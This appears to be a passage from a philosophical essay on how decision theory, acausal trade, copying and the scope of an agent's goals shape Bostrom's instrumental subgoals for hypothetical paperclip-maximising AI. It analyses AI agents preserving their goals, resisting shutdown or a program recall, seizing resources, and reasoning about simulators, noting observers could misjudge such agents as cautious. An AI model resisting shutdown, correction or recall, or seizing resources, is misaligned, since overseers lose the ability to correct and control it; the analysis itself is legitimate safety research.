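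Suppose an act loses 1 unit here but is evidence that each of 1,000 correlated copies in unreachable universes gains 1 unit. The net result is a loss of 1 under causal decision theory and a gain of 999 under evidential decision theory. If an agent gives evidential theory a 1 per cent chance of being right and weights each theory's stakes by its probability, it has about 10 units in favour of the act and about 1 against. The weighted total favours the act whenever the probability of evidential theory is above 0.1 per cent.

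This requires an impersonal goal that counts outcomes in all worlds. If only outcomes in the agent's own universe count, the copies' gains are excluded and the act loses 1 unit under both theories. The same is true for an agent that counts only its own units, even if the copies are nearby.

The version that MacAskill and colleagues discuss in most detail depends less on other universes. It is a Newcomb problem in which the open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the closed box holds ten or none. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box saves an expected 8.8 more lives than taking both according to evidential theory, and one fewer according to causal theory. Without any correlated agents, an altruist needs to give evidential theory a probability of slightly more than 10 per cent before taking only the closed box.

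At a probability of 1 per cent, correlated agents would have to multiply the evidential stakes by 11.25. Even if one agent's choice raises the chance that others take one box by only 1 per cent, 1,025 others facing similar problems are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think far more may exist, given Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives. Many of those people would live in the part of the universe we can affect, so a single-world altruist could accept much of this argument. But such an altruist can't count the further increase in the stakes from places no one here can reach.

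The number of correlated agents doesn't determine which act the correlations favour, because some agents may tend to take two boxes when this one takes one. If they outnumber the agents who tend to make the same choice as this one, evidential theory recommends taking two boxes, and the large stakes then favour that act. MacAskill and colleagues think it more reasonable to expect others to resemble oneself, and that an exact balance between the two groups would be a striking coincidence. To predict what a machine will do, one would therefore need to know which agents it is correlated with, as well as that its goal covers all worlds.

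The wager also depends on the agent hedging, which means giving weight to a theory it thinks is probably wrong. To see why an agent might hedge, suppose the open box holds a stick of gum and the closed box holds either a million doses of the cure or nothing. Under causal theory, the agent should take both boxes to get the gum. Someone with even modest doubts about causal theory might reasonably give up the gum. But any method of weighing the theories is itself a theory about how to decide, and the agent may be uncertain about that too. This could lead to a regress, which MacAskill and colleagues call a major challenge and assume somebody can solve.

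A more basic difficulty for claims about convergence is that the wager applies only to agents that are uncertain which decision theory is right. A machine whose code simply calculates which act causes the most clips doesn't assign a probability to causal decision theory, so it has no uncertainty to hedge. The wager greatly reduces the credence an agent needs in evidential decision theory, but the agent must still be able to take the theory seriously and let it influence what it does.

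### Comparing stakes across theories

To weigh 10 units against 1, an agent has to measure the stakes of both theories on the same scale, and it isn't obvious that it can. Someone undecided between two moral theories faces a similar problem when one theory counts lives and the other forbids certain acts, since neither theory provides a way to compare a forbidden act with a number of lives.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, the agent maximises expected value, and the theories differ only in which probabilities it uses. Evidential theory uses the probability of an outcome given the act, and causal theory uses the probability that the outcome would happen if the agent performed the act. Each outcome can therefore have the same value under both theories. Using the same values seems especially natural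 for an agent with an explicit utility function, because a paperclip is worth the same amount whichever rule the agent follows.

An opponent may say that this scale unfairly favors evidential theory. A similar problem arises with total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. If the theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, then giving one unit of welfare to each of n people is n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view. An agent that hedges between these theories will nearly always follow the total view. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that scale, and one could object in the same way to a scale on which evidential theory nearly always determines what the agent does.

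MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which the evidential stakes are lower. An agent raising money for charity can take only a box that may hold $20,000, or take the box and a sure $10,000. Its evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, and will give whatever it gets to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. The twins' choices are perfectly correlated. The stakes are still $10,000 under causal decision theory, but the twin reduces them from $9,600 to $4,800 under evidential decision theory.

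The case shows that the common scale doesn't guarantee a win for evidential theory. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that evidential theory will win almost every time, because the same authors think cases like the evil twin are rare. They can fairly reply that evidential theory would win so often because of how many correlated agents exist, not because of the scale. But then the outcome depends heavily on estimates of how many agents there are and how closely their reasoning is related.

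In an infinite universe, those estimates hardly matter. One way to compare acts there is to add up expected value over larger and larger regions around the agent, and prefer the act that eventually stays ahead. If correlated agents continue to outnumber anti-correlated ones as the region grows, the evidential stakes increase without limit while the causal stakes stay the same. An agent that gave evidential theory any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, would then have to act as though it were true. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can reject hedging, the common scale or this way of comparing infinite worlds. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with the comparison, which is that it can rank two worlds differently just because the same people, at the same levels of welfare, are in different places.

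## What copying and uncertainty about location do to indexical goals

A causal agent may have reason to rewrite its decision rule before a predictor examines it, and an agent with an indexical goal may have reason to rewrite the goal too. Suppose an agent wants clips for itself, and an engineer is about to start a second instance of it. "For itself" will refer to a different beneficiary in each instance, and the agent may not like how its successors will interpret the phrase. If capable agents usually drop indexical goals for this reason, it matters less whether a thesis about capable agents covers such goals.

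### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory (UDT), doubts that indexical goals would last. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists problems that the theory raises, and the first is that indexical values are not "reflectively consistent". An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by its own goal and decision rule, it would choose to keep both. Wei Dai adds that UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values. Its utility function, u(w), scores whole worlds and has no centre c to mark which individual is the agent. Yet people do seem to have indexical values, and he doesn't know what to do about that.

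The claim goes back to his earlier essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- A perception-based agent scores only what it perceives. The example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and maximises the reward it expects to receive.
- A described agent has a fixed score for worlds, and the score includes a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out.
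- A narrowing agent also scores worlds, but its score changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

According to Wei Dai, perception-based and narrowing agents are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. In the coin-toss version of that puzzle, a predictor asks the agent to pay if the coin lands tails, and rewards it on heads if it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, both agents would have wanted to be the kind that pays.

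An agent whose goal picks it out by description doesn't have this problem, but its goal isn't indexical by the centred-worlds test. If the goal is "that the machine built in this factory at noon on 3 May gets clips", a duplicate built the next day has the same goal and will work to get clips for the original. A stable selfish goal is therefore a goal about one particular individual, which any agent could share.

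One reader of the essay suggested that AIXI would pay if it counted revenue across all its copies in the multiverse, since some copies would see the coin land the other way. Another replied that the predictor could use the parity of the quadrillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. That digit is the same in every universe, so no copy would collect the reward. The first reader answered that predictors in other universes would ask about other digits. But AIXI discards every possibility that contradicts its observations, so once it knows which digit is at stake, those universes no longer affect its choice. Widening an agent's goal to cover more worlds doesn't help if its way of updating then excludes them.

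Wei Dai thinks the described design can't be how people work, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. A reader replied that a pointer would be enough. For example, a number in a computer's memory might mean "the data at this position in this machine's files". The number still refers to the same data if someone carries the computer into another room, but it refers to something else if someone copies it onto another computer. "Whoever has this goal" is a pointer of that kind, and it is much shorter than a description and works just as well until someone copies the agent.

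### A bargain before noon

Suppose an engineer will copy an agent at noon and then offer copy 1 a choice. If copy 1 pays 1 unit, copy 2 gets 10. Before noon, the agent thinks it has an even chance of waking up as either copy. If it binds both copies to pay should they turn out to be copy 1, it can expect

½ × (−1) + ½ × 10 = 4.5 units.

If the copies aren't bound, copy 1 will refuse once it learns which copy it is, because it would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. Both copies then get 0. Wei Dai made the same argument in a reply to a reader of his essay, using a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for oneself and 2 for the other copy. He concluded that an egoist facing copying would want to become a different kind of agent.

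Binding works here even for a causal agent, because the commitment causes copy 1 to pay. It doesn't require exactly even odds either. If the agent gives copy 2 a share k of its concern, binding is worthwhile when 10k > 1 − k, that is, when k > 1/11. An agent that considers copy 1 its only true continuation has k = 0 and will leave copy 1 free to refuse.

The agent can't foresee every offer its copies will get, so a general policy would be better than a single promise. Suppose an offer takes x units from one copy and gives y units to the other. With an even chance of being either copy, the agent values accepting it at (y − x)/2, so it wants its successors to accept whenever y is greater than x. A copy that gives both copies' units equal weight accepts exactly those offers. The agent therefore has reason to make its successors neutral among themselves. It serves its present goal, "that I get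 units", by giving them the goal "that we two get units" instead.

One respondent to the 2023 post goes further and argues that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and irrational not to. The respondent compares indexical values to inconsistent preferences over time. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. In 30 days, that person will disagree with today's plan to wait for the £110. The respondent expects rational agents to settle disagreements both between copies and across time through internal negotiation.

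That seems too optimistic if negotiations start late. Before noon there is only one agent, which can settle the matter alone. After noon, copy 2 has nothing to offer copy 1, so a copy 1 with no prior commitment has no reason to make a deal. The pressure to drop an indexical goal therefore depends on whether the agent foresees the copying and can rewrite itself first.

The time at which the agent rewrites itself also determines whom it continues to care about. In Wei Dai's account, a narrowing AI that judges by its current values would freeze them, turning itself into a described agent. If it does this before noon, it continues to care about both copies, but if copy 1 does it just after noon, it cares only about copy 1. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and restore their earlier values. Someone who restored the values they had before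 their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Wei Dai doesn't say whether freezing or restoring is right. But a machine that judges changes only by its current goal has no reason to restore its earlier values, because it no longer cares about the additional people those values covered.

### Impersonal goals can be unstable too

Another reply to the 2023 post objects that non-indexical values aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent updates on what it observes. Suppose an agent in the counterfactual mugging wants as many clips as possible, no matter whose. On tails it is asked to give up one clip, and on heads it receives ten if it would have given up the one on tails. Before the toss, being willing to give up the clip is worth 4.5 clips, as in the earlier version with two universes, but an agent that updates refuses after seeing tails.

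The calculation is the same as in the copying example, with heads and tails in place of copy 2 and copy 1. In both cases the agent wants one policy before it learns where it is and another afterwards. So the objection that an agent can be unstable without an indexical goal seems right.

An agent that updates may have reason to change its decision rule whichever kind of goal it has, but an indexical goal gives it an additional reason to rewrite itself before copying, so the two kinds of goal need not be equally unstable. Copying creates a conflict only when the goal is indexical. If the agent about to be copied wants clips no matter whose they are, copy 1 makes the sacrifice without any commitment, because doing so adds nine clips to the total.

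An updateless rule would also solve the copying problem. Copy 1 would pay, because it would follow the plan that looked best before noon. But it would then act just as if it had always cared about both copies, and in that sense the theory rules out an indexical goal.

In the same discussion, one participant suggested favouring the original instance as an indexical goal that could survive reflection. An instance that couldn't tell whether it was the original or a copy would serve the original's interests, so the two wouldn't compete. Another participant doubted that "the original" is always well defined. If an engineer loads one file onto two machines at the same moment, neither machine has a better claim to be the original. The first participant fell back on favouring whatever the original would have named as its successor if it had foreseen the situation, which is again the choice the agent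 faces before noon.

### How far the neutrality reaches

A commitment covers only copies made after it. Suppose an engineer copied the same program yesterday, and that copy, copy 3, is running in the next building. Today's agent knows that it won't wake up as copy 3. If copy 1 later gets a chance to give up 1 unit so that copy 3 gains 10, today's agent has no reason to make copy 1 do so. Its successors will care equally about copies 1 and 2 and not at all about copy 3. Copy 3 may treat its own successors the same way, which would produce separate families of copies that care only about their own members.

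Duplicates in unreachable galaxies are in the same position as copy 3. They would exist because matter happened to fall into the same arrangement twice, without any copying. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. An agent that reasons causally has no reason to accept the brand, but if it and the other agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of them to bear it. Duplicates that arose independently have no such ancestor to brand them. Quantum branches are again the exception, since the agent before the split is their common ancestor.

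Copying can therefore turn "clips for me" into "clips for my successors", but not into "clips everywhere". A reply to the 2023 post suggests a way to go further, using the example of an agent that wakes up with its utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening it, the agent could commit to cooperating with everyone who is ever in the same situation. This cooperation would probably raise the total, and so raise what each agent can expect. But the argument requires an agent that can make choices before it knows its goal and that treats strangers' commitments as linked to its own. A causal agent that starts out wanting clips for itself does neither.

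A family whose members are neutral among themselves can still take advantage of everyone else. Another reply in that discussion describes a prisoner's dilemma tournament between two groups, each of which can coordinate and cares only about its own members. The earlier button dilemma can illustrate this, with players who meet in random pairs and can't tell which group their partner belongs to. The left button gives the player one clip, and the right button gives the partner three. If a group that makes up a fraction f of the players switches from left to right, each member gives up one clip and gains 3f clips on average. The group therefore presses right only if f is greater than 1/3.

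Suppose a group with 90 per cent of the players presses right and a group with the other 10 per cent presses left. Members of the large group then average 2.7 clips each, and members of the small group average 3.7. An agent that expects its copies to be a small minority among anonymous strangers has a reason to make them neutral among themselves and, in this game, a reason not to extend their concern to anyone else.

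### Adding up the copies

When the agent bargains before noon, it doesn't matter whether it adds up its copies' units or averages them, because paying raises the sum by 9 and the average by 4.5. The method matters if the number of copies depends on chance.

Armstrong analyses a case in which a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one agent on heads or two identical agents on tails, each in a separate room. The agents don't know how the coin landed. Each can buy a ticket that pays 1 on tails. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agents should assign to heads. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair, and others say 1/3, because only one of the three situations an agent could be in involves heads.

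Armstrong derives the right choice from what the agents care about, without settling that probability. He assumes that how a choice came about makes no difference to what one should do, so the agents can reason as if a predecessor had existed before the toss and bound them to a policy. Let x be the price of the ticket. If the predecessor sums over copies, the policy of buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

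which is positive when x is below 2/3. If it averages, the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

which is positive when x is below 1/2. At a price of 0.6, agents that sum buy the ticket and agents that average refuse it, although they agree about every fact.

The highest price an agent will accept also depends on the size of the group it cares about. Suppose agents average over everyone they care about, including N bystanders who exist however the coin lands. Setting the expected gain to zero in Armstrong's formula gives a highest acceptable price of 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N). This is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.65 with ten, and approaches 2/3 as N grows. An agent that averages over a large population therefore behaves almost exactly like one that sums, even if none of the bystanders has a ticket.

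Selfish agents are harder to classify because the usual picture of selfishness covers a single body with a single continuous future and doesn't specify what to do about duplicates. Armstrong labels the two possible agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one of them, with equal probability, and if it lands tails, it creates both. The table shows how the policy of buying scores for Sleeping Beauty.

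| What the agent counts | Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over copies | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average over copies | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, so a world with only Snow White doesn't matter to her, and she buys at the same prices as an agent that sums. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about whoever has her mind. If only Snow White exists, Sleeping Beauty counts her as the same person, and she buys at the same prices as an agent that averages.

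The physical version is reasonable because someone who doesn't exist can't lose money. The psychological version is also reasonable because, if the two agents are exactly alike, it is hard to say what would be different if the machine had created only "the other one". Armstrong doesn't think either is the correct account of selfishness. He thinks an agent's preferences determine which notion of identity is useful to it, not the reverse. He also considers selfishness an unstable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have reason to do so.

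Armstrong's results for selfish agents also assume the principle that two situations call for the same choice if they offer the same linked decisions with the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist could reject this, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want others to follow the principle, including their own future copies. That is a good reason for an agent to build the principle into its future copies, but a weaker reason for an agent that the machine has just created without a predecessor to follow it.

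Copies also stop being identical once they have different experiences. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, agents handle this by looking for beliefs about their joint choices that come true if they all hold them. For identical agents, "We will choose alike" is such a belief, but "We will choose differently" isn't, because they would choose alike even if they believed it. Suppose each of two clip maximisers has an independent 50% chance of valuing the ticket at 0.05 more than its face value. They can still rely on choosing alike if the price is below 2/3 or more than 0.05 above it. If agents differ more than this, they also need an agreed way to divide the gains, which the theory doesn't supply.

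The dispute affects the earlier copying argument. An agent that expects to wake up as one of two copies gives each copy half its concern, so it averages their clips. An agent that thinks two successors with a clip each are twice as good as one will sum the clips instead. Both agents have reason to make their successors impartial towards one another, but they will install different policies if the number of successors is uncertain. We therefore can't predict which bets an agent's copies will take just from knowing that it wants clips for itself and foresees copying.

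### An agent that may be in a simulation

An agent can be uncertain about its location without expecting anyone to copy it. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a simulation. Suppose an agent gives this a probability of 0.2 and must choose between seizing resources and showing restraint. Seizing resources is worth 100 outside a simulation and nothing inside one. Restraint is worth nothing outside, but inside, the simulator would reward it with 500. The expected value of restraint is then 0.2 × 500, or 100, and that of seizing resources is 0.8 × 100, or 80. With these payoffs, the agent should hold back whenever it thinks the probability of being in a simulation is above 1/6.

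This is causal reasoning under uncertainty about location, though it resembles an acausal deal because the agent gives something up for the sake of someone it can't observe. The agent's restraint causes the reward if it is in the simulation, and expanding would cause the gain if it is outside. It doesn't have to treat its choice as evidence about anyone else's, or care about any other instance. A causal agent that wants something only for itself can therefore reason this way, even if it would ignore every offer from an agent in another galaxy.

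Simulators may also find indexical goals the easiest to reward. To satisfy the goal "that I keep running", a simulator only has to leave the program on. Simulated paperclips may not count towards a goal that there be paperclips, so the simulator might have to make real ones. In trade between universes that can't reach each other, the impersonal goal is easier to reward, because a trading partner elsewhere can make paperclips but can't keep an instance running here.

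The argument depends heavily on what simulators want. Let r be the probability that the agent is in a simulation that rewards restraint with 500, and e the probability that it is in one that rewards expansion with 500. Restraint is better if

500(r − e) > 100(1 − r − e).

If r is 0.2, the two sides are equal when e is only 0.05. An agent that has no idea what simulators would reward should set r and e equal, in which case it expands.

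The probability of 0.2 also depends on how the agent counts its copies. Suppose one instance certainly runs outside the simulation, and there is a 1/4 chance that a simulator is running a second instance with exactly the same experiences. If the agent weights each instance by the probability that it exists, its probability of being the simulated one is ¼ ÷ (1 + ¼), or 0.2. If it instead splits each possible world's probability equally among the instances in that world, the probability is ¼ × ½, or 0.125, which is below the threshold of 1/6.

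Armstrong's method gives the same split without using either probability. An agent that sums over its copies values a policy of restraint at ¼ × 500, or 125, and expansion at 100, so it holds back. An agent that averages over its copies values restraint at ¼ × 250, or 62.5, and expansion at ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 50, or 87.5, so it seizes the resources.

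## Which subgoals change with the range of goals

Whether the agent in a possible simulation seized resources depended on whether it summed or averaged over its copies. Such details affect some of Bostrom's subgoals much more than others, as a comparison of three paperclip makers shows. The indexical agent wants to make as many clips as possible itself, within its reach. The impersonal single-world agent wants as many clips as possible within its reach, no matter who makes them. The all-worlds agent wants as many clips as possible, no matter who makes them or where. All three are initially assumed to follow causal decision theory and to value each additional clip that counts toward their goal equally.

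### Survival

Bostrom notes that people usually value their own survival for its own sake, but that artificial agents need not. If an agent's final goal is "that I survive", survival isn't a subgoal, and the convergence thesis adds nothing to the prediction that the agent will try to survive.

The indexical clip maker has a different final goal, and it almost has to survive to achieve it, because only the clips it makes itself count. An agent with an impersonal goal can be replaced by any capable agent with the same goal. Bostrom thinks advanced software might swap memories, download skills and redesign its own personality, so that a population of such agents would look more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests that it might then make more sense to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. An agent distinguished that way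 would survive largely by having its goal continue.

Suppose a machine has a 30 per cent chance of breaking down. It can buy armour, which cuts the risk to 10 per cent, or a duplicate that has the same 30 per cent risk and breaks down independently. The chance that at least one machine keeps working is 91 per cent with the duplicate and 90 per cent with armour, so an impersonal agent should buy the duplicate if one working machine is enough. The indexical agent should buy armour, because the duplicate leaves its own chance of survival at 70 per cent.

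The more duplicates there are, the less any one instance matters to an impersonal agent. With k duplicates, this instance's survival raises the chance that at least one survives by 0.3^k, the chance that none of the duplicates does. That is 30 percentage points with one duplicate and 2.7 with three. When every machine adds to the output, losing one matters more, but still no more than losing the resources needed to replace it.

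Bostrom doesn't discuss what this implies for shutdown, but it seems to follow that an impersonal agent might let an engineer switch off one instance and still resist a recall of the whole program. An observer who had seen only the shutdown could wrongly conclude that the agent would accept the recall too.

Copies in unreachable galaxies are useless as backups because they can't make clips here. The all-worlds agent therefore has just as much reason as the single-world agent to keep some clip maker running nearby. This also holds under evidential reasoning if distant copies face the same choice and decide alike. A thousand such copies make both the gains and the losses about a thousand times larger, so the better option stays the same.

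### Keeping the goal

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a strong version of the argument for goal preservation. In this version, an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function will never choose an act that it can foresee would alter that function.

An example from Gallow shows that "never" is too strong. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button gives it the goal of pressing the other one as often as possible. It could keep its present goal by pressing only the right button, but then it would never press the left one. If it presses the left button, it will next want to press the right one, which restores its original goal, so it presses the left button every other turn.

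*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, and that an agent can drop a goal without breaking this requirement. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She hasn't failed at her goal on Monday, because nobody has offered her cake, and by Tuesday she no longer has the goal.

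Southan claimed that an agent wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if it dropped its goals, so instrumental rationality alone gives no reason to expect goals to last. He wasn't predicting that AI systems would drop their goals, and in an online discussion of the paper he agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

A critic replied with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

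Southan and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it has stopped having the goal. The critic answers that irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, and that Marian already failed to take them on the first day.

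The critic seems to be right about the agents that most convergence arguments assume, which judge the whole future by their present goal. Another participant in the discussion made the difference explicit. Let V₀ be the agent's present scoring function, Vₜ the one it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The agent could maximise either of these:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]  or  E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

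Suppose an agent that keeps its goal will make 100 clips. It could instead adopt a scoring function that awards 1,000 points for doing nothing. By the first formula, keeping the goal scores 100 and changing it scores 0. By the second, keeping it still scores 100 but changing it scores 1,000, so the agent should switch. Southan accepted neither description of his view. He thought dropping a goal needn't satisfy anything and doesn't leave anything unsatisfied either.

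Part of this disagreement is about the indexical "my", though neither side puts it that way. The goal "that my goals not go unmet" refers to whatever goals the agent has at the time, so dropping an unmet goal is one way to satisfy it. The goal "that the wall be blue" doesn't mention anyone's goals, and an agent that wants this gains nothing by ceasing to want it. The timing problem is therefore much more convincing for agents that care about meeting their own goals, as such, than for the three clip makers.

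The clip makers differ in whose goals they need to preserve. An impersonal agent can lose its own goal without much harm to that goal if enough capable copies keep theirs. Copies with the goal "that I make clips" don't help the indexical agent, because each works for itself. The indexical agent would do better with an assistant whose goal was to keep that particular machine supplied. If it foresees that someone will copy it, it may also have reason to give up its indexical goal, as in the bargain before noon.

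A further complication with single-world goals is that "the part of the universe I can affect" shrinks over time. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows how this can bring agents with the same values into conflict. In its example, A and B each want the highest average welfare among people in their own causal future. A acts first and creates either one person with welfare 0, who will be gone by B's turn, or one person with welfare −1, who will live alongside the people B creates. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

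| A creates | B creates | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0 | One person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One person at 0 | Three people at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One person at −1 | One person at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One person at −1 | Three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If A creates the person at 0, B will create the person at 6, which leaves A with an average of 3. A therefore creates the person at −1, because B will then create three people and the average will be 3.5. Both A and B would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

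Tarsney and Thomas note that A and B could also be one machine at two times. The earlier stage would then have reason to rewrite the goal so that it always covered the region within reach at the start, changing the goal's wording to preserve what it was about. This conflict doesn't arise if the average covers everyone everywhere, or if value is summed instead of averaged, because people who have dropped out of reach then add the same amount whatever the machine does next.

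The all-worlds agent has its own reason to edit its goal. Bostrom observes that an agent may discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes too many resources, given how unlikely it is to affect a decision. If the agent reasons causally and its goal adds up clips across worlds, the part about unreachable places never affects a decision. By extension, the agent could stop keeping track of those places, and so become a single-world agent, without reducing the number of clips anywhere. It would have reason to hesitate if it doubted its physics or its decision rule, since an error in either could make the discarded part matter.

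Evidential reasoning gives the all-worlds agent a different reason to depart from its goal, because a compromise might bring it more clips from elsewhere. But as Bostrom's footnote about evidential agents allows, the agent could act on the compromise without adopting it as its final goal, and keeping the original goal can be an advantage.

In the earlier trade, 100 units of resources make 100 clips or 300 staples in A's universe, and 300 clips or 100 staples in B's. Suppose A is an evidential agent that thinks there is an even chance that B exists, and is certain that B will choose as A does if it exists. Making staples is then worth 150 expected clips, and making clips is worth 100. If A rewrites its final goal to value clips and staples equally, it will keep making staples even if it finds proof that B doesn't exist. If A keeps its goal and finds out whether B exists before choosing, it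 can expect 200 clips, because it will make staples only if B exists.

A still has to bind itself not to go back to making clips once it learns what B *chose*. So the trade gives A reason to commit to a policy that lets it return to clips in one case but not the other. This policy differs from simply making clips, but A's final goal can stay the same throughout.

### Resources

An impersonal agent wants resources to go wherever they will make the most clips, even if another agent ends up with them. Suppose each of the three clip makers has 100 units of resources and can make one clip per unit, while a neighbour with the same impersonal goal can make two. The impersonal agents should give the neighbour all their units, but the indexical agent should keep its own. If the neighbour makes staples instead, all three should keep their units. Bostrom's prediction of an expanding sphere of infrastructure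 holds in each case, but an indexical agent needs that infrastructure to supply its own production.

Counting distant paperclips makes no difference here, because for a causal agent they add the same constant to every option. Tarsney and Thomas call a way of ranking worlds separable if one can ignore whatever two worlds have in common when comparing them.

Many goals aren't separable in this way once chance is involved. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the total number of clips, so each extra clip adds less utility than the last. It can either make 100 clips for certain or take an even chance of making 300 or none. Another 10,000 clips exist in places it can't reach.

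| Which clips count | 100 clips for certain | Even chance of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Only clips at home | 10 | 8.66 |
| Clips everywhere | 100.50 | 100.74 |

The single-world agent takes the guaranteed option and the all-worlds agent gambles. Between 10,000 and 10,300 clips, the square-root curve is almost a straight line, so the all-worlds agent values each extra clip about equally and chooses the option with the higher average, which is the gamble, at 150 clips. It prefers the gamble whenever there are more than 12.5 clips elsewhere, and at exactly 12.5 the two options are equally good.

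This matters for resource acquisition because acquiring more resources is often riskier than working with those already in hand. An agent with diminishing returns could be willing to risk everything within its reach if it counted paperclips everywhere. Someone who assumed that it counted only the paperclips in its own world might mistake it for a safely cautious agent.

Diminishing returns can also make the all-worlds agent less acquisitive. Suppose it also values leaving a meadow undisturbed for its own sake, at 5 units of utility, but could use the meadow to make 100 clips. If only clips at home count, those clips are worth 10 units, so the agent makes them. If 10,000 clips elsewhere also count, the extra 100 are worth only about 0.5, so it leaves the meadow alone. Counting the distant clips makes the agent more willing to gamble with clips but less willing to sacrifice other things it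 values to make more.

Evidential agents complicate the square-root case because the distant total may no longer be constant. Suppose there are 100 agents in all, each in its own universe and choosing between a sure 100 clips and the gamble. They all decide alike, and there are no other clips. If they all play safe, the total is 10,000 and the utility is 100. If they all gamble on separate coins, the total will probably be near 15,000, and the expected utility is about 122. But if the gamble depends on something that is the same everywhere, such as whether a physics theory is true, they will all win or all lose. The expected utility is then half the square root of 30,000, or about 87, so playing safe is better.

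Goals about averages behave differently. Tarsney and Thomas's main result is that many rankings that don't simply add up value come to agree with ones that do when a large enough population exists whatever the agent does. Average utilitarianism, for example, comes to favour adding anyone whose welfare is above the average of that background population. They suggest that the background is very large, though they consider the existence of other civilisations entirely speculative. The whole universe appears to be at least 100 times the size of the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it should be beyond our reach.

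The same mathematics applies to an agent that wants clips to have the highest possible average quality. Suppose it can make either one clip of quality 10 or 100 clips of quality 6. If only its own universe counts and there are no clips there yet, it should make the single clip, which takes hardly any resources. Suppose instead that the average also covers 10,000 distant clips of quality 5. The single clip would raise the average to 5.0005 and the hundred would raise it to 5.0099, so the agent wants as much wire as it can get. If the distant clips are of quality 7, the hundred would lower the average, and the agent should make the single clip. The amount of resources it wants then depends on the quality of clips it will never see.

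Some easily satisfied goals can stop giving an agent any reason to acquire resources when they cover everything that exists instead of only what the agent can reach. An agent that wants at least one clip to exist within its reach has to make one, and by the reasoning that Bostrom applies to an agent that wants 32 clips, it might then gather resources to keep checking that it had succeeded. If the goal is that at least one clip exist *anywhere*, it may already be met, and an agent that was certain of this would have no reason to acquire anything. An agent that was 99 per cent sure could still raise the probability by 0.01 by making a clip, which is reason enough to act if it wants nothing else and acting has no downside.

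### Better reasoning and better tools

Cognitive enhancement and better technology are the subgoals that depend least on the range of goals. An all-worlds agent can act only in its own universe, so it needs to understand that universe and work efficiently in it just as much as a single-world agent does. An indexical agent needs the same abilities to make paperclips for itself.

Bostrom's qualifications also apply whatever an agent's goal covers. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Similarly, an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker may not gain much by removing every inconsistency from its beliefs. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to improve itself would just delay the milk. In each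 case, whether an improvement is worthwhile depends on how much the agent has left to do and what it would have to give up to improve.

An agent's goals affect which improvements it will accept. Suppose the only available upgrade starts a smarter instance on new hardware and switches off the old one. Both impersonal agents should accept as long as the new instance shares their goal and will make more clips. The indexical agent should accept only if it regards the new instance as itself. If a smaller upgrade that left the present instance running were also available, it might settle for that.

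Trade can also change what an evidential all-worlds agent chooses to learn or build. Suppose A is certain that B's choice will mirror its own, and A can make only one improvement to its factory, raising its yield either from 1 to 2 clips per unit or from 3 to 4 staples per unit. A single-world A should improve its clip machines and make 200 clips. If A counts clips in all worlds, it should improve its *staple* machines, because it can then expect B to improve its own clip machines and make 400 clips. Both agents want better technology, but an observer would have trouble inferring the second agent's goal from its factory.

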